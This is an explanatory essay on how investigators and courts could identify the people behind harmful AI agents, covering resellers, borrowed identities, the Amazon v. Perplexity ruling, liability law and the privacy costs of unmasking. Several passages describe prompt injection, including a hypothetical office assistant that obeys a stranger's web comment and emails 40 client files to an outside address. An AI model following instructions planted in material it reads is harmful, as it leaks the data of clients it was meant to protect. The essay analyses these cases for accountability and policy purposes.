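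Some users don't know which model they are using. Over ten days, Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 of its customers' requests to Claude through 5,380 fraudulent accounts, most of which appeared to be in Singapore and Japan. The customers thought they were using Moonshot's own model, Kimi. If one of them had been running a harmful agent, a search for a planted code could have led to an Anthropic account under a false name in Singapore, while Moonshot held the customer's real details.

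Xiaomi saved its users' sessions and replayed them to Claude. A planted code could therefore turn up in an account whose holder never ran the agent, at a time when the agent wasn't running. Limiting the search to a short time window would exclude most of these copies.

Proxy services often save and sell their customers' exchanges, so they may have prompts that the model provider has already deleted. But they may not answer investigators honestly. One Russian- and Ukrainian-speaking group advertised cheap access to Claude, secretly sent its customers' requests to a different model, and stole the customers' Anthropic credentials to sell to other resellers. Those customers' own agents would have left no record at Anthropic, but Anthropic's records of other people's agents could have carried the customers' names.

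### False and borrowed identities

An account opened in a real person's name can get that person arrested, which is worse than the time an investigator wastes on a made-up name. Identity checks can increase this risk because a verified name looks convincing. Anthropic describes a criminal who lured people into completing a genuine identity check and then took over the verified session. The provider's file would then contain the victim's real document and face. The best evidence that the victim isn't the operator is the device and network address used for later logins, which shouldn't match the victim's.

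Some people willingly lend their accounts, to a friend or for money. They can often name the borrower, which may be the best lead in the case.

An operator's messages may also identify them when the account details don't. Anthropic worked out that two members of a Chinese-speaking hacking group were undergraduates in Hunan province, and that one of them was interviewing for a job at a security company. It presumably learned this from what they had told Claude.

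### Hijacked agents and divided work

Someone can take control of an agent by putting instructions in material it will read, a technique called prompt injection. In one of Anthropic's cases, a Russian-speaking criminal did this to an AI vendor's automated testing system, which leaked the vendor's keys for several model providers. The vendor then appeared to be the source of both the leak and the attacks the criminal ran with its keys, although it hadn't chosen to do either.

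MJ Rathbun's operator used several companies' models, and a network of fraudulent dating apps did so on a much larger scale. Claude wrote about 2.36 million messages in two weeks while posing as people who didn't exist. A small model from another company suggested replies for paid human workers to send, and a third model made the pictures. The instructions to Claude looked like ordinary role-play, and no single exchange revealed the fraud.

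Each provider could have kept perfect records and still missed the operation. Anthropic shared its findings with the other AI companies, which helps connect their evidence, but no general rule requires such sharing. Anthropic also found that the apps' central server was on Google Cloud, so Google should have had a customer record for the whole operation.

### Models on the operator's own machine

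An operator who runs an open-weight (downloadable) model on their own computer leaves no log at a model provider. Police may find the prompts on the computer if they seize it, but they have to identify the operator first.

The best open models are now close behind the best closed ones. Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) put the gap at about three months on 3 December, and Epoch AI's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (2026) put it at six to seven months for hacking in October. Someone can therefore probably run a hacking agent today that is about as good as the best public ones of last spring, without any model provider seeing it. Much less capable models are enough to write insulting blog posts or run furniture scams.

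Nobody knows what share of harmful agents leave no log at a model provider. Anthropic's reports don't measure it, because the company finds its cases in its own records. The share may be smaller than the benchmarks suggest, since the largest open models need hardware that few people own. Many operators will rent the hardware, which creates a record at a cloud host, or pay a company that hosts the model and may keep logs like any other provider. The criminals who stole access to Claude also seem to have thought it was worth the trouble and the risk.

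### The Ninth Circuit on who "accesses" a computer

Even if investigators learn exactly what everyone did, a court still has to decide who is responsible. The Ninth Circuit, which covers California and other western states, was the first federal appeals court to consider this question for AI agents under hacking law. It ruled on 4 August 2026 in *Amazon v. Perplexity*.

Perplexity's Comet browser has an optional AI assistant that can shop for the user. According to *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (Rijo, 2026), the assistant takes screenshots, sends them to Perplexity's servers and gets back instructions for navigating the site. Only the browser on the user's computer exchanges data with Amazon.

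Amazon told Perplexity to keep its agents out of Amazon's store, and Perplexity chose not to have its assistant identify itself. Amazon sued in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act and a similar California law. In March 2026 a district judge ordered Perplexity to keep the assistant out of Amazon accounts.

The federal Act punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a protected computer without authorisation. The appeals court reasoned that "whoever" means a person, which in law includes a company, and that the assistant is "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes" (quoted in Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit*). Under the Act, therefore, the assistant itself can't be the one that accesses the computer.

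The court then had to decide whether the shopper or Perplexity had accessed Amazon's computers. Access means entering a computer system or part of one, and the court held that, on these facts, the shopper did so with the assistant's help. Perplexity did not enter merely by receiving screenshots and sending instructions. The judges also worried that Amazon's reading of the law could make ordinary shoppers criminals for helping Perplexity break in.

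The court lifted the order because it found Amazon unlikely to win, but this was not a final judgment. It declined to decide whether a company could control an agent so closely that the company itself would be the one gaining entry, or whether Perplexity could be liable in tort, the law of civil wrongs such as negligence. In a footnote, the court added that Amazon can still regulate its users through its terms of service.

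#### Which person?

In the Amazon case, the shopper was the operator, the account holder and the owner of the computer. The judges didn't have to decide who accesses a system when those are different people, or when a stranger takes control of the agent.

The result may also depend on where the agent runs. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) points out that a court might rule differently if the agent contacted a website directly from a company's servers. Stockopedia reports that at the hearing in June, Judge Eric Tung suggested the user might be giving Perplexity a key that it then used to enter Amazon's computers. The court rejected this description for Comet, but it would fit an agent that browses from its developer's data centre much better.

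In *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, McCarthy (2026) welcomes the ruling as better law than the district judge's. In comments on the same post, the law professor Eric Goldman warns that a developer who does more for its users might cross an undefined line and become the party that matters legally. He expects inconsistent rulings and expensive lawsuits over where that line is.

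Amazon asked the full court to reconsider, but the Ninth Circuit left the ruling in place on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). Amazon then filed an amended complaint that relies more on contract law. The complaint also accuses Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that evidence from its own servers contradicted, according to Constantin's *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (2026). The ruling depends heavily on how the servers work, so new evidence about them could change the conclusion about who did the accessing.

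OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face is simpler in this respect because OpenAI ran the agents itself, but intent is difficult to establish. Techdirt describes a general view that a hacking charge is unlikely, partly because no human decided to break in, but argues that the ruling shouldn't reassure OpenAI much. It also points out that websites that want to keep agents out now know to sue the users.

### Negligence, agency and criminal intent

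Most victims of agents won't have a case about access, so they will have to rely on older law, in which responsibility usually depends on what a person knew and could have prevented. A provider's record of who held the account gives little evidence of either.

A negligence claim requires a duty to take care, a failure to do so, and foreseeable harm as a result. This suits a case against an operator who gives an agent a combative personality and then barely monitors it. The operator will argue that nobody could have predicted what the agent would do, which becomes harder to believe as incidents accumulate. Since January 2026, California has barred people who develop, modify or use an AI system from arguing in their defense that it acted autonomously. They can still dispute that the harm was foreseeable or that they caused it. Many courts also restrict negligence claims for purely financial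 loss, so the cheated furniture seller would do better to sue the operator for fraud.

In agency law, an agent is someone who acts for another person, the principal, with that person's consent. An employee is one example, and the employer is generally liable for what the employee does within the scope of the job. AI agents are not agents in this sense under the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential summary of US law, which treats a computer program as an instrument of whoever uses it. The Ninth Circuit's word "tool" fits this view. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal likewise rejected Air Canada's argument that its website chatbot was responsible for its own statements.

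Calling the software a tool stops the operator from blaming it the way an employer might blame a disobedient clerk. But people aren't automatically liable for all the harm their tools cause, especially if the tools were stolen, so a victim will usually still have to prove fault.

Criminal law is stricter. Just Security's *Artificial Guilt* explains that most US crimes require the defendant to have known the facts that made the conduct criminal, and that someone who helps with a crime must intend it to succeed. For some offences, consciously ignoring a serious risk is enough. After a self-driving car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, prosecutors charged the distracted backup driver but nobody at the company. A California jury convicted Marjorie Knoller of murder after her dogs killed a neighbour. She had ignored repeated warnings and about 30 earlier incidents. The murder charge led to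 a long dispute on appeal.

If the harm is serious enough, an operator who keeps an agent running after several complaints is in a position more like Knoller's. The complaints in the operator's mailbox might then be better evidence than any prompt. But recklessness wouldn't be enough for the hacking offence in the Amazon case, which requires intentional access.

Companies that supply the tools are harder to convict. Just Security compares FedEx, which allegedly kept shipping drugs for illegal online pharmacies despite warnings, with Backpage, a website whose staff edited prostitution advertisements to disguise them. Prosecutors dropped the FedEx case four days into the trial but won convictions against Backpage's officers. A model provider that gives a scammer the same service as everyone else looks more like FedEx, while a reseller that helps customers evade bans is closer to Backpage. Prosecutors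 would still have to prove that the reseller meant to further its customers' crimes.

### An employee's agent and a stranger's instructions

An insurance broker buys an AI office assistant from a software company, which runs the assistant on a hosted model through the software company's own account. The broker's IT manager connects the assistant to the staff's mailboxes and the client files. An employee asks it to compare the prices of three removal firms. On one firm's website, a visitor has left a comment telling AI agents to collect client files and email them to an address in the comment. The assistant reads the comment and sends 40 files to a stranger from the employee's mailbox.

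The email log points to the employee. The model provider's record names the software company, whose own records lead to the broker. All the records are correct, but none identifies the person who wanted the files.

The prompts are much more informative. They should contain, in order, the employee's request, the comment, and the model's requests to open and send the files. If the visitor has since deleted the comment, the provider's log may hold one of the few remaining copies.

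| Person | What the records can prove | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Employee (typed the task) | They asked for removal prices, and nothing else | Whether they knew about the comment |
| Broker (operator) | It let the agent read client files and send email without approval | Whether a careful firm would have done this |
| Software company (developer and holder of the model account) | Which safeguards it built, and which warnings it had received | Whether a better design would have prevented the leak |
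| Model provider | Its model read the comment and asked to send the files | Whether it owed the broker's clients any duty of care |
| Hijacker | Someone posted the comment, and someone opened the stranger's mailbox | Their names, and whether they are the same person |

The first row matters because a dishonest employee could have staged everything by posting the comment from home, then asking the agent an innocent-looking question that would lead it to the page. The prompts would look the same either way. To rule this out, an investigator would need the login addresses for the stranger's mailbox and the removal firm's record of who posted the comment.

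If the employee is innocent, they have no criminal intent, and asking for removal prices is hardly careless. The hijacker is the obvious criminal, but they only wrote some text, and software that the broker had authorised opened the files. A defence lawyer could use the Ninth Circuit's reasoning about Perplexity to argue that sending instructions to an agent isn't access.

This argument should probably fail. Amazon's shoppers chose to use Perplexity's assistant, but nobody at the broker agreed to take instructions from a stranger. The court also left open the possibility that someone could gain entry by controlling an agent. Techdirt makes a similar distinction for Robert Morris, who was convicted for releasing an internet worm in 1988. His conviction didn't depend on the worm being a person. He had written and released it himself, and it entered other computers without a user acting as an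 intermediary.

The clients whose files leaked would probably sue the broker first. They know who the broker is, it owed them a duty to protect their files, and it may be insured. The broker could then try to recover the money from the software company, though that company's contract probably limits what it has to pay.

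## Privacy and the right to act anonymously

The provider records that identify an agent's operator can also identify the author of an anonymous post. In 2025 and 2026, the US government demanded such records to identify people who had criticised its immigration enforcement. These cases are the best available evidence of how a government might misuse a system for identifying agent operators.

### Subpoenas for the names of government critics

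Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) and its parent, the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), first sought information about ICE's online critics through administrative subpoenas, which their own agents issue. DHS sent tech companies hundreds of these subpoenas in a year, according to the ACLU's *Lawsuit Alleges Sprawling Federal Grand Jury Investigation into Anonymous ICE Critics Online* (2026).

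*A List of ICE Subpoenas to Tech Companies* (Trujillo, 2026), published by the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, collects 15 examples. The government withdrew ten of them, mostly after a user or company objected. In three others, the company handed over data: Google on a student who had attended a pro-Palestinian protest, PayPal on a racial justice group, and T-Mobile on a journalist and others. EFF points out that these demands usually become public only when a user hears of one and goes to court, so resistance probably worked less often than the list suggests. Gizmodo's *Reddit, Meta, and Google Voluntarily Gave DHS Info of Anti-ICE Users* cites a New York Times report that Reddit, Meta and Google had each complied with some requests.

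Prosecutors then turned to grand jury subpoenas, which are harder to fight. In March 2026, a Reddit user challenged a DHS demand based on a law about imports and tariffs. The government withdrew the demand, but within days prosecutors sought the same information and more through a grand jury subpoena. The Civil Liberties Defense Center's *CLDC Responds to Federal Court Decision* (2026) reports that a judge refused to quash this subpoena in June. *Court Should Curb Abuse of Grand Jury Subpoenas Targeting Social Media Users* (Trujillo, 2026) reports that the user's appeal was pending in late October.

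No judge reviews a grand jury subpoena unless someone challenges it. According to Just Security, the challenger must then prove there is "no reasonable possibility" that the records are relevant to an investigation. In Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Wants to Know Who on Reddit, X Criticizes ICE’s Tactics* (2026), a former prosecutor said she had seen one person try this in 37 years, and that person lost.

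The ACLU has counted at least 35 such subpoenas in what prosecutors call "Investigation 18", and thinks there are many more. On 16 November 2026 it filed a class action for four anonymous users of Bluesky, Instagram and X. One had written "Burn ICE to the ground" in a discussion of a shooting. Another is a student who posts mostly about soccer and had apparently posted nothing on the date in the subpoena (Sellers, 2026, *The Trump Administration Is Using Subpoenas to Identify Online ICE Critics*).

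*Feds trying to unmask ICE critics with grand jury* (Robinson, 2026) reports that ICE denied trying to suppress speech and said it investigates all credible threats to its staff. Some of the posts use violent language, so this explanation may be true of some of the subpoenas, but it is harder to believe in the soccer fan's case. The government has until 14 December to respond, and the judge will hear the request to halt the investigation on 6 January 2027, according to ABC News' *ACLU seeks court order blocking Trump administration's efforts to unmask ICE critics* (2026).

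Government critics have reason to fear being identified even if prosecutors never charge them. David Streever of Rochester, New York, sent ICE's leader an email comparing him to a Nazi. Agents came to his home, and he received a written warning to stop. In *An ICE critic's email prompted a visit to the man's NY home*, Sundaram (2026) reports that a judge found in September 2026 that the government's threats had probably violated Streever's right to free speech.

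### Could unmasking be limited to harmful acts?

One of the Investigation 18 subpoenas asked for names, addresses, device identifiers, network addresses and billing information. An investigator tracing an agent would ask for nearly the same information.

Better tracing of agents could give the government powers it lacks today, although the best reply to the fear of misuse is that it already has them. That reply is largely right about records that companies keep anyway. But many critics now have accounts with no real name attached, and a subpoena for one of these might produce only a throwaway email address. If the law required identity checks, the same subpoena would produce a name from a passport. A routine way of searching prompts for a phrase would also be new, and it could be used to find a protest slogan as well as a planted code.

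The software can't distinguish a scam from a protest, so any limit has to come from rules about who may request a trace and why. These rules are hard to enforce. DHS cited a law meant for customs in its demand about the Reddit user, and the limit worked only because Reddit told the user, who found a lawyer. Officials could also interpret "harm" broadly. If an activist's agent collected reports of immigration raids and sent out alerts, they could easily call that a threat to officers.

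A more reliable limit would be to require investigators to show a judge evidence of a specific offence before a provider names an agent's operator. This would be easy in a hacking or fraud case, where the victim has server logs or a bank statement. It would be harder where the alleged harm is something the agent wrote, which is also where the risk of abuse is greatest. Police can get a name with just a subpoena today, so the requirement would slow them down somewhat, but they could have the provider preserve the records while they waited.

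### A pamphlet or a car

The main constitutional authority for anonymous speech is *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission* (1995). Margaret McIntyre handed out leaflets against a local school tax, some signed only "Concerned Parents and Tax Payers". Ohio fined her $100 under a law requiring campaign literature to carry its author's name. The Supreme Court held that the law violated the First Amendment. It reasoned that anonymity protects people with unpopular views from retaliation, and that authors may decide whether to include their names. The Court accepted that people can abuse anonymity, but it thought Ohio could punish fraud directly without making every pamphleteer sign.

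AI tools can help people stay anonymous. A whistleblower can have a model rewrite a memo so that colleagues don't recognise the style. Someone planning to leave an abusive partner can have an agent look for flats and legal help, and a dissident can have one translate and publish reports from a protest. But the model provider ends up with a record of what each of them was doing.

Whistleblowers have some reason to worry about being identified through provider records. In 2017, prosecutors investigating a government contractor subpoenaed Glassdoor, a site where employees rate their employers, to identify people who had reviewed the contractor. The prosecutors considered the reviewers possible witnesses, not suspects. CDT (2017), a civil liberties group, argued that unmasking them under a weak standard would have an "immense chilling effect", but the Ninth Circuit enforced the subpoena because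 there was no evidence that the investigation was in bad faith. This is one reason the ACLU is now trying to prove bad faith. Journalists may be better protected. *A federal appeals court blocks the DOJ from searching journalists’ records* (Tameez, 2026) reports a November ruling in a leak investigation, but that ruling may not cover a source's own account with an AI company.

Supporters of identifying operators could reply that running an agent is more like driving a car on a public road than handing out a pamphlet. A driver can hurt strangers without meaning to, so the state requires a number plate. The police can use the plate to look up the car's owner, but it doesn't show the owner's name to everyone.

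This comparison works well for agents that log in to other people's systems, spend money or send messages in bulk, but badly for agents that mostly write. MJ Rathbun did some of each. Submitting code to strangers' projects is a bit like driving, while publishing an opinion about a named person is closer to what McIntyre did, even if a machine chose the words.

The records that make number plates traceable can also put people in danger. In 1989 a stalker murdered the actress Rebecca Schaeffer after a private investigator got her home address from California's motor vehicle records. Congress restricted access to such records in 1994.

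Cars generally need license plates on public roads but not on private land. A similar rule for agents would require identification for a few risky actions but not for buying access to a model, so someone could still use a chatbot to draft a leaflet anonymously. The comparison with driving doesn't justify a much broader requirement.

Keeping a name on file without displaying it has some legal support. In 1999 the Supreme Court struck down a Colorado rule that made people collecting petition signatures wear name badges. The Court contrasted the badge with a signed statement that collectors filed afterwards, which exposed them to less harassment.

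### Private prompts and stolen passports

A subpoena to a social media company can reveal who wrote a public post, while prompts can also reveal the drafts that person decided not to publish and what they were afraid of. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users, more than a million people, had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. An agent that manages a mailbox also sends the provider emails from people who never agreed to use AI.

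The usual reply is that a provider can disclose a user's name without disclosing their prompts, which police normally need a warrant to get. That is a good reason to keep requests for names separate from requests for prompts. But separating them doesn't protect people whose prompts a court orders disclosed in someone else's lawsuit, as happened in the New York Times case.

Identity documents create a different risk, because thieves want them. Three companies disclosed breaches in 2025:

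- Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange, said criminals had bribed support staff to copy the data of 69,461 customers, including images of identity documents.
- Tea, a dating safety app for women, exposed about 13,000 selfies and photos of identity documents.
- Discord, a chat platform, said hackers might have obtained photos of about 70,000 users' government IDs through a contractor that handled disputes about users' ages.

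Tea said it had kept its old data to comply with law enforcement requirements on cyberbullying, which means it kept the data partly so that investigators could trace people. The Discord breach suggests that companies can't avoid the problem by leaving the documents with a contractor.

A provider could greatly reduce this risk by deleting the images within days and keeping only the verified name and date of birth. An investigator would lose the photograph, which can help when someone has used a stolen passport. But a name is usually enough to continue a trace, and it is much less useful to a thief than a passport scan.

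### People shut out and people who get round the checks

Some people can't pass an identity check, and some who could are afraid to try. A person in a poor country may have neither an accepted document nor a bank card. An immigrant without legal status in the United States may have a valid foreign passport but not want to show it to a company that ICE can subpoena.

OpenAI and Anthropic don't offer their services in some countries, including Iran. A dissident there who wants a leading model has to go through a reseller, which may save and sell their prompts. Stricter checks would push more people to these resellers, where they would be less safe and harder to trace.

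A provider could offer unverified users a chatbot but not an agent with tools. Someone who needs legal advice or a translation would still get most of the benefit. But this would also limit people who already have the fewest resources to the less capable product.

Critics also argue that identity checks burden honest people while determined offenders evade them. The poor record of banks' anti-money-laundering checks gives this argument some support. Defenders answer that many operators of harmful agents aren't hiding. Chocron and colleagues describe ordinary mistakes such as an overly broad objective, a faulty stopping condition or a misconfigured tool.

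Defenders of identity checks are right that the checks would identify operators who cause harm by mistake, but these operators' names matter least, because a provider can email them or suspend their API keys without knowing who they are. A victim of such a mistake still needs a name to seek compensation. Apart from compensation, checks would mainly help with operators who are too careless to hide in advance but would ignore a complaint. Nobody knows how many of these operators there are, so it is hard to say whether the benefit would justify checking everyone.

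### Splitting the identity between two agencies

Several designs try to let a court identify an operator while hiding the name from everyone else. China has built one on a national scale. He, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents*, describe the system, which was due to launch publicly in the third quarter of 2026. Three of the paper's four authors work for state bodies that take part in it. It works like this:

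1. A person proves their identity once to the Ministry of Public Security, which includes a face check. The ministry sends the State Information Center, a separate agency, a reference number for that person but no name.
2. The person installs the center's software on their own machine and registers a public key for each agent. The center issues a digital credential stating that a verified person is responsible for the agent.
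3. When the agent calls a service that requires accountability, it presents a fresh proof based on this credential. The service checks the proof and keeps a record of it, without learning who the person is.
4. If the agent does harm, a legal authority takes the service's record to the center and compels it to give up the reference number. The authority then compels the ministry to match the number to a name.

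The ministry keeps the operator's name and the center keeps the record of the agent, so a thief or corrupt official who gets into only one database can't link a person to an agent. Websites and companies never have the name, so they can't leak it. Registration is voluntary under current law, but services can refuse agents without a credential.

The operator still has to trust the state, because both agencies belong to it. He and colleagues acknowledge that nothing technical stops a government from compelling both to cooperate for a bad reason. Neither agency notifies the person being traced, and no overseer can currently combine the two agencies' logs to check how officials have used the system. They also expect a black market in verified accounts, as other real-name systems have produced, so a trace may lead to someone who sold their identity. They argue that a country shouldn't use such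 a system unless its courts can restrain the authority doing the tracing. They don't say whether China meets this condition, but a dissident there would be unwise to count on it.

A victim can't use the system directly either. If MJ Rathbun had carried such a credential, GitHub would have had a record of the proof, but Scott Shambaugh would have had to persuade the authorities to start a trace.

#### More than two keyholders

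A stronger version encrypts the name and divides the key among several independent bodies, so that a minimum number must cooperate to read it. He and colleagues concede that this would resist abuse better than their own design, because no single body can decrypt a name, even if it breaks the rules.

Suppose each keyholder independently has a 10% chance of giving in to an improper request and a 10% chance of failing to answer a proper one. The table compares requiring both of two keyholders with requiring any three of five.

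| | Both of two | Any three of five |
|---|---|---|
| An improper request succeeds | 1% | 0.9% |
| A proper request succeeds | 81% | 99% |

With five keyholders, the system is slightly harder to abuse and much more reliable. But the advantage disappears if one government can give orders to all five. A court, a privacy regulator, a university and two civil liberties groups would be a better choice than five ministries. Some keyholders could be in other countries, though that could slow an urgent trace.

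### Proving that someone is a person

A personhood credential lets someone prove that they are a real person without giving their name. *Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) proposes a version in which each issuer gives a person at most one credential.

*Clear Human Web* (Porcelli, 2026) describes how this could work with the digital identity wallets that EU countries must offer residents for free. The user shows their wallet to an issuer once and gets a limited number of tokens. The issuer uses a blind signature, which lets it sign each token without seeing it. The user's browser then uses up one token at each website that asks. The website can check the signature, but the tokens don't show who the user is, even if the website and the issuer compare records.

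Users have to trust the issuer to give tokens only to real people, but they don't have to trust it to keep their browsing secret. Websites can still see a visitor's network address unless the visitor hides it.

People may let agents spend their tokens, so the tokens would limit how many agents one person could present as separate visitors. This would make it harder to run thousands of fake accounts. But people can sell their tokens, and Porcelli notes that users of Idena, an earlier personhood system, rented out their keys.

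Tokens like these don't help identify the operator of a harmful agent, because a court can't order the issuer to reveal a link it never had. They suit services where the main problem is the number of bots, but an agent that can move money or break into a computer needs some kind of record that a court can open.

### Notice to users and published counts

Telling users about a request is much simpler than any of these systems, and it has already stopped some demands. In September 2025, Meta told ICE that it lacked the legal authority to demand the names behind accounts that tracked immigration enforcement in Pennsylvania. Meta still told the users that it would comply unless they went to court within ten days, according to Techdirt's *Some Tech Companies Have Privately Pushed Back On ICE Subpoenas* (2026). The users went to court with the ACLU's help, and ICE withdrew the demands. Without the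 notice, Meta's private objection might not have protected them.

Ten days isn't long to find a lawyer, and some people don't realise the notice is real. Sellers reports that one of the Bluesky users thought it was a scam.

If a user might destroy evidence, a provider can save a copy of its records before telling the user that they have been requested. If that isn't enough, a judge can order secrecy. *DC Circuit Strikes Down Social Media Subpoena Gag Order* describes a 2025 ruling that prosecutors can't decide for themselves which subpoenas a general secrecy order covers.

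Published counts could show whether investigators mostly use these powers against criminals or critics, but only if the counts are detailed enough. Reddit reported 21 administrative subpoenas from DHS in the second half of 2025. Three sought information on 11 users who had criticised ICE, and the government withdrew those three after Reddit objected. Most of the others looked routine. According to EFF, Reddit seems to be the only company that counts DHS subpoenas separately. A model provider could count each agency's subpoenas separately and publish how many accounts it searched for a phrase, how many matched and how many users it notified.
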